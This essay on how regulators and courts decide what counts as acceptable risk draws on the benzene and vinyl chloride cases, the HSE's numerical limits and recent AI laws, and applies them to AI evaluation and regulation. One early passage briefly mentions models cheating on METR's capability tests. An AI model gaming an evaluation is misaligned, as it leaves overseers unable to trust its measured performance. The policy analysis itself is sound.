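If every laboratory chooses its own cases, raters and scoring rules, nobody can tell whether one system is safer than another or whether this year's version is better than last year's. Companies could also pick whichever standard made their products look best. Wallach and colleagues take this worry seriously and quote a journalist's complaint about "a tangle of sloppy tests". They propose standardising the measurement process, with a stated definition and procedures for every test, so that people can see which results are comparable.

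People can also compare systems without agreeing on one standard, as long as testers apply several and keep each of them fixed. For example, anyone who counts cheating as failure can compare METR's figure of 11.3 hours with other models' results under the same rule, and ignore METR's other two figures. As with rival limits, people need to choose between the rules only if the models rank differently under them.

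Suppose the company retrains the medical chatbot and the doctors read another 20,000 conversations. The number that a majority calls dangerous falls from 6 to 4, but the number that at least one doctor calls dangerous rises from 36 to 50. If the company published only the majority's verdict, it would report an improvement. Readers who saw both figures would want to know what the doctors had started to worry about.

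They should also ask whether the change from 6 to 4 is real, since it could easily be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. With the rest, people may be arguing about differences that are due to chance, whichever standard they use.

A company that reports twenty results can still advertise only the best one, so it should announce its main measure before the test and publish the other results beside it. Readers also can't apply a standard that needs information nobody collected. If the doctors never looked for signs of dependence, B can't work out from their labels how common dependence is, and somebody will have to read the conversations again.

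## How do laws and company policies decide which risks are acceptable?

Unlike testers, who can publish several results and leave readers to apply their own limits, regulators have to either let a factory run or shut it down. Legislators often write "safe" or "acceptable" into a law without saying how much risk that allows, and agencies, courts or companies then have to work it out. American and British authorities had been doing this for decades before anyone tried it with AI.

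### "Safe" is not "risk-free"

People who breathe a lot of benzene, a liquid found in motor fuels and solvents, are more likely to get leukaemia. In the 1970s, American employers could expose workers to an average of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut this limit to 1 part per million, though it hadn't found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

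The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Under the law, OSHA's standards had to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Four of the nine justices concluded that OSHA had to find that workplaces were unsafe before issuing a standard. In their view, a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where in that range a risk becomes significant.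 Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion.

Stevens also tried to work out what OSHA and the industry disagreed about. The industry had presented an estimate that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on that figure, and Stevens saw three possible reasons. OSHA might have thought that the new limit would save more lives than that, which would be an empirical disagreement with the industry. It might have thought that saving two lives every six years was enough to justify the change, a normative disagreement. Or it might have thought that the law required the lowest feasible limit however few lives it saved, which would be a disagreement about what the law means. Stevens concluded that OSHA had made no findings that could support the new limit on either of the first two grounds.

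The industry's estimate is about 1 death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about 1 in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. That is half the risk that Stevens said a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could perhaps have accepted the industry's figure and still called the risk significant. Instead, it cited a study of about 600 people in which seven more had died of leukaemia than expected over 25 years, or about 1 extra death a year for every 2,100 people. Those people had breathed more benzene than workers did in the 1970s, so part of the dispute was about how far their deaths could predict anyone else's.

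The same three justices also required OSHA to show that a significant risk at the old limit was more likely than not. A 50% cut-off treats an unnecessary regulation as exactly as bad as a missed danger, according to the decision rule for weighing two kinds of mistake. But Stevens allowed OSHA to interpret its data cautiously, even if that risked protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. This lets OSHA give more weight to missed dangers through its risk estimates, where outsiders will find this harder to notice.

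Congress had already narrowed the harms the law covered. An early version would have protected workers from "any impairment of health". Senator Dominick asked how anyone could comply with that in Florida, where mosquitoes bite people at work, and Congress changed "any" to "material".

Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against OSHA for a different reason. He thought the law did not specify how safe workplaces had to be when no completely safe level was known or achievable. In his view, Congress had to make that choice itself, so this part of the law was unconstitutional. The other four justices dissented.

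### First a safe level, then a margin

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants so as to leave "an ample margin of safety". One of these pollutants was vinyl chloride, a carcinogen that the plastics industry releases. The EPA set the limit at the lowest level that the best available technology could achieve, because it thought a stricter limit would cost far too much for the benefit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that if scientists couldn't identify a harmless level, the EPA had to ban emissions.

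In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. The EPA had warned that a ban on all such pollutants would end steelmaking and coal-fired power generation, and the judges didn't believe Congress had intended this without discussing it. But they also thought the EPA should have based its decision on what was safe, not on what factories could afford. The agency's lawyer had told them that if a pollutant was known to do harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99 when a lower one would cost too much.

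The judges told the EPA to decide in two steps. It first had to determine how much of the pollutant was safe, meaning that the risk to health was acceptable, without considering cost or technology. It could then choose the safety margin, taking into account cost, what technology could achieve and scientific uncertainty.

The first step sets a threshold, and the second serves partly as a standard of proof, because it protects people against errors in the estimate. Scientists often knew only what high doses of a pollutant did, so they estimated the effect of low doses by drawing a straight line down to zero. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that this method shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic" and not because anyone has observed it.

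This separation is useful because it stops a company from arguing that a risk is acceptable just because removing it would be expensive. But benefits can still influence the first step. The judges told the EPA to decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", and repeated the Supreme Court's remark that few people consider driving a car unsafe. People accept the danger of driving because they want to get somewhere. If trains took everyone everywhere just as quickly and cheaply, the same number of car crashes might look unacceptable. So if the threshold for a pollutant is set by comparing it with driving, it depends partly on how useful driving is.

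### Three numbers in Britain

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which uses numbers to sort risks by a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Chance of death in a year | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable for any but fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable if others impose the risk on them for society's benefit |
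| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Someone who worked for 40 years at the workers' limit would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed by the job. The limit for the public is ten times stricter and matches the upper limit Starr proposed for nuclear power. HSE defends the lowest figure by comparing it with people's overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but saves many more by powering homes, lifts and life-support machines.

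HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, 1 in 21,438 construction workers died at work, a rate about a twentieth of the limit. Most industrial risks therefore fall in the middle region, where employers have to keep reducing the risk as long as this is reasonably practicable. HSE has found that following established good practice is usually enough, so employers don't often have to argue about the numbers.

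A risk below all the limits can still be a problem. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, a level of risk that would normally be broadly acceptable. HSE took firm action anyway, because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping simple safety checks to save money. The average death rate didn't show who faced the risk or how cheaply someone else could have removed it.

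HSE admits that its limits reflect the values of the people it consulted as well as what is practicable, and that another society might choose differently. Under its separate limit for accidents with many deaths, a major industrial site shouldn't have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. This limit goes back to Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial installations endangered nearby residents. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after some improvements. HSE then turned that decision into a general guideline.

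The framework is still in use. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages and didn't intend to change its principles.

These numbers give odd results when applied to AI. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 1%. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, that gives each person about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is just inside HSE's limit for the public. Yet one of those sceptics thought a 1% risk was far too high. Both judgments can hold because HSE's limit applies to each person's risk, regardless of how many people would die together.

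The limit for large accidents doesn't solve this problem. A 1% chance over 77 years is about 1 in 7,700 a year. Read literally, the limit would allow that risk of a catastrophe that killed billions, though it was designed for accidents that kill 50. HSE points readers to methods for extending the limit to other numbers of deaths, but warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

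Ordinary AI products raise a milder version of the same problem. If 100 million people each ran a one in a million risk of death from a chatbot every year, about 100 would die annually. HSE recognises that a low risk to each person may be unacceptable once added up across everyone exposed, but its three numbers don't determine when.

### Acceptable compared with what?

Baruch Fischhoff, who had studied which risks people accept, thought regulators should stop looking for an acceptable level of risk, though he could see why they wanted one. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), he explains that a fixed level would give designers a clear target. Regulators could settle the moral questions once, and their technical staff could then check compliance mechanically. The public could see how well the regulator was protecting it without having to understand the technology.

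But people accept risks as part of choosing between courses of action. Someone might drive home late at night or wait until the drunk drivers are off the road, depending on how much the delay matters to her. If she decides to drive, the risk is acceptable to her given what she gains and what else she could do. She might still refuse an equal risk that brought no benefit, or accept a larger one for a bigger benefit. Fischhoff and several colleagues had published a book on the subject in 1981, and by 1994 he thought that people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

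The EPA reached a similar conclusion while preparing its response to the vinyl chloride case. It surveyed the risks that Americans face and the limits that various institutions had set, and found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Acceptability depended on factors such as whether people had chosen the risk, whether anyone compensated them for it, and what the alternatives were.

British planning rules also take account of the alternatives, so they may treat new and existing housing differently even when the danger to a resident is the same. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises against most new housing developments near a chemical plant if residents would have more than a 10 in a million chance of being killed each year, a tenth of the highest risk it regards as tolerable for the public. For large accidents, it reasons that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is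 fairly cheap, while making an existing development equally safe can cost a great deal.

A single limit for the medical chatbot may therefore be wrong for some patients. Someone who would otherwise ask nobody may be much better off with the chatbot, but someone who could call a nurse who makes fewer mistakes would be worse off, unless the nurse's line is always busy. A and D might both be right if they are thinking of different patients, and a regulator could account for this by approving the chatbot only where patients can't easily reach a nurse.

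Khlaaf and Myers West would object to using the nurses' record as the limit. They reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk for AI in defence, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A chatbot that gives the same bad answer to everyone who describes chest pain in a certain way poses a different danger from a tired nurse, even if both make the same number of mistakes. That is a good reason to compare more than error rates. But if patients would otherwise call the nurses, the nurses' mistakes still matter, because patients will suffer from them if the regulator keeps the chatbot off the market.

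### Better for everyone, or better overall?

Weighing benefits requires deciding whose benefits count. A common method is to add up a technology's benefits and costs for society as a whole. Fischhoff objects that this allows a technology that makes most people slightly better off and a few people miserable. Economists sometimes defend the method on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. But it doesn't require the winners to do so, and the same people may lose repeatedly.

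Fischhoff proposed a stricter test, on which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He describes a middle-aged employee who moved next to a factory for the cheap housing and short walk to work, and a child living beside the same factory whose parents couldn't afford to leave when it opened. A limit on each person's risk applies equally to both. Fischhoff's test compares each person's risk with what that person gets in return, which may be nothing for the child.

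Taken literally, the test lets anyone who would be left worse off block a product. If the chatbot became so popular that the nurses' telephone line closed, a patient who can't use a computer would be worse off, and the chatbot would fail the test however much it helped others. Fischhoff expected compromises in practice. He wanted the test to create a presumption against products that failed it, so that a company would have to do more for the people its product left worse off, for instance by paying to keep the telephone line open, or argue for an exception.

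The test also requires finding out what people would accept. Regulators can't interview everyone about every technology, because people need a lot of time and information to give a considered answer. They can survey a sample to learn which kinds of trade-off most people would accept, then apply the answers to particular cases. Fischhoff warned regulators not to rely on experts' ideas of what the public wants, because experts disagree about this and rarely talk to the public.

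His warning also applies to polls about AI. A person who says she would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from AI may be imagining a cure for cancer or a slightly better search engine. Unless the pollster specifies what she would get, and what would happen if companies went more slowly, a regulator can't learn much from her answer. She may also feel differently about a risk a company imposes on her than about one she chose by using its product.

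### Who sets the limit for AI?

Two policies can both call for safe AI but differ over which harms count. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature had just passed. The Blueprint covered harms that people suffer when a system is used normally, including discrimination, while SB 1047 covered mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and violate the other. Neither document specified what level of risk was low enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but it would have required developers to guard against an "unreasonable risk" of the harms it covered, and judges would probably have ended up deciding what was reasonable.

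The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright, such as some kinds of facial recognition, because legislators decided that their risks were unacceptable. For other systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 9 requires the company that provides the system to identify its risks, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and make sure that whatever risk remains "is judged to be acceptable". That wording doesn't specify who judges the risk or what the limit is, so the company has to make the first judgement itself. But it must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a limit that fits the results.

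A code of practice published in 2025 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it write their own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, explain them, and allow a safety margin for what they don't know. This looks a lot like the two steps the American judges required of the EPA, except that the regulated company takes both.

California tried again with SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose such a risk. The state can fine them if they don't follow their framework.

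SB 53 and HSE's guideline for industrial sites describe disasters of about the same size, but only HSE's guideline sets a limit on their likelihood, 1 in 5,000 a year. Under SB 53, a developer that thinks its model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and one that insists on a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 could both publish their frameworks, follow them and obey the law. If both companies gave numbers, readers could at least compare the two frameworks.

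Companies tend to define their thresholds by what a model can do, as OpenAI does with its critical level for cyber-attacks. Testers can check a threshold like this before anyone gets hurt. But it measures risk only indirectly, because risk also depends on who uses the model and how well its safeguards work. Two companies that agree a model has reached the critical level may still disagree about how likely a disaster has to be before they refuse to release the model.

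Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They think companies do this because governments and international bodies haven't agreed on how much harm from AI the public should tolerate. They contrast this practice with Starr's view that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with estimating the size of a risk. Starr saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts also decided whether to accept the risk. That may be too strong, since every engineer who approves a design accepts some risk on other people's behalf, though usually within limits that somebody else has set.

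Governments can also let experts choose which harms to consider without explaining how they should choose. Dobbe complains that the *International AI Safety Report* lists many risks, from cyber-attacks to copyright infringement, without saying how its authors chose them or whether the list is complete. If legislators copy such a list into a law, any harm the experts omitted may go unregulated.

### Four ways to decide

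These examples include four ways of setting a limit, which governments can combine.

| How the limit is set | Example | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator publishes a number | HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year for the public | Anyone can compare a measured risk with it | It may not suit a new kind of hazard |
| The law prescribes a process | Risk management under the EU's AI Act | It can adapt to each product | Two companies can follow it and accept very different risks |
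| The developer writes its own criteria | Frameworks under California's SB 53 | The developer knows its system best | It profits from a loose limit and others bear much of the harm |
| Public representatives deliberate | Parliament and ministers on Canvey Island | People who face the risk have some say | It is slow, and may settle only one case |

A numerical limit works well when people can measure the risk. HSE could count how many construction workers died in a year and compare the total with its limit. The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI has no quantitative risk estimates or guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields, as Dobbe notes. If a law said that a new model may have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, the company and its critics would produce different estimates, and the regulator would have no accident record to check them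 against. The limit would settle the normative disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, but people would still disagree about whether the model meets it.

A process is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a company tested for a danger, recorded the result and planned a response. But a company can complete every step and still accept a risk that almost nobody else would. The judges in the vinyl chloride case saw this problem in the EPA's rule. The agency had argued that following a certain procedure would automatically provide an ample margin of safety. It mentioned the health risks before and after regulation but didn't explain whether they were significant.

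Developers' own criteria are the quickest to write and the easiest to revise when someone discovers a new danger, but they are just as easy to relax. If a law makes companies follow the criteria they publish, a cautious company that promises a lot may face more legal risk than a reckless one that promises little, which gives every company a reason to promise less.

The Canvey Island decision suggests how public deliberation could work for AI. Parliament considered estimates of a particular danger to particular people, rather than trying to define "acceptable" for every industry, and ministers took responsibility for the decision. A government could do the same with one kind of AI risk, such as help with biological weapons, and let regulators extend the decision to similar cases. But Canvey Island had a known population living around plants that already existed. An AI model can affect people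 in countries whose parliaments never discussed it, and companies may replace it before the debate ends.

### Should the law leave "acceptable" open?

One argument for an open term is that nobody can write detailed rules for every workplace or machine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") explains that the phrase lets the regulator set goals for employers without prescribing how to meet them. Employers may have to adopt a better safety device once it becomes affordable, even if Parliament hasn't changed the law. This flexibility matters even more for AI, because a rule about today's models could be out of date within months.

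Open terms also help people work together. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on its definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, biological weapons and lost jobs under the heading of safety, and people who cared about any of these could support it. Judges and legislators rely on similar "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Yet Wang thinks the loose term can hide political choices. For example, restrictions on selling computer chips to China count as a safety measure if the danger is that China gets powerful AI first, although the rivalry may make a catastrophe more likely.

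The best argument for a fixed limit is accountability. If a law requires only that risks be acceptable, a company can say that it found them acceptable, and a regulator can say that it disagrees. An outside auditor who has to certify that a system is acceptably safe can judge it only by the company's own criteria or her personal opinion. Legislators can also use a vague word to avoid an unpopular choice, which was roughly Rehnquist's complaint about the law on benzene. A senator can vote for "safe workplaces" without risking his career, as he might if he voted to allow one death in every thousand workers.

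Fixed limits are hard to update, which their supporters sometimes overlook. If Congress had written a limit of 10 parts per million into the law in 1970, OSHA couldn't have changed it when new studies linked benzene to leukaemia until Congress acted again. Stevens described a more flexible method, in which OSHA could set a limit of, say, 5 parts per million but require employers to keep monitoring workers exposed to less than that. If some of them fell ill, the agency would have evidence for a stricter limit. A regulator could similarly approve a chatbot at one error rate and require the company to report what happens to patients.

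The two American cases also show that a legislature can leave "acceptable" undefined and still require a named body to choose a limit, publish its reasons and defend them in court. Neither court said what the right limit was. The US Supreme Court refused to say which facts would make the risk from benzene significant, and the D.C. Circuit refused to tell the EPA how to decide what was safe. Both agencies still lost, because they had never found that one level of risk was too high or that another was acceptable.

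That arrangement would satisfy much of the argument for a fixed definition. Auditors would have a criterion, and people who disliked it would know who was responsible for it. The regulator could change it when the technology or public opinion changed, as long as it announced the change before seeing a particular company's results. But someone still has to decide how independent the body that sets the criterion must be. If the developer sets it, as under SB 53, only customers, reporters and employees can challenge the developer's reasons, and none of them can make it choose a stricter limit.

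An auditor would also have to be able to check the limit. She can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 conversations on a specified test, but she can't yet find out whether a new model has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 50 people. A regulator could therefore set a public limit on deaths and injuries, then say which test results it will accept as evidence that a system meets it. Critics who think the tests miss a danger could dispute whether those results show that a system meets the limit, without reopening the question of how many deaths are too many.
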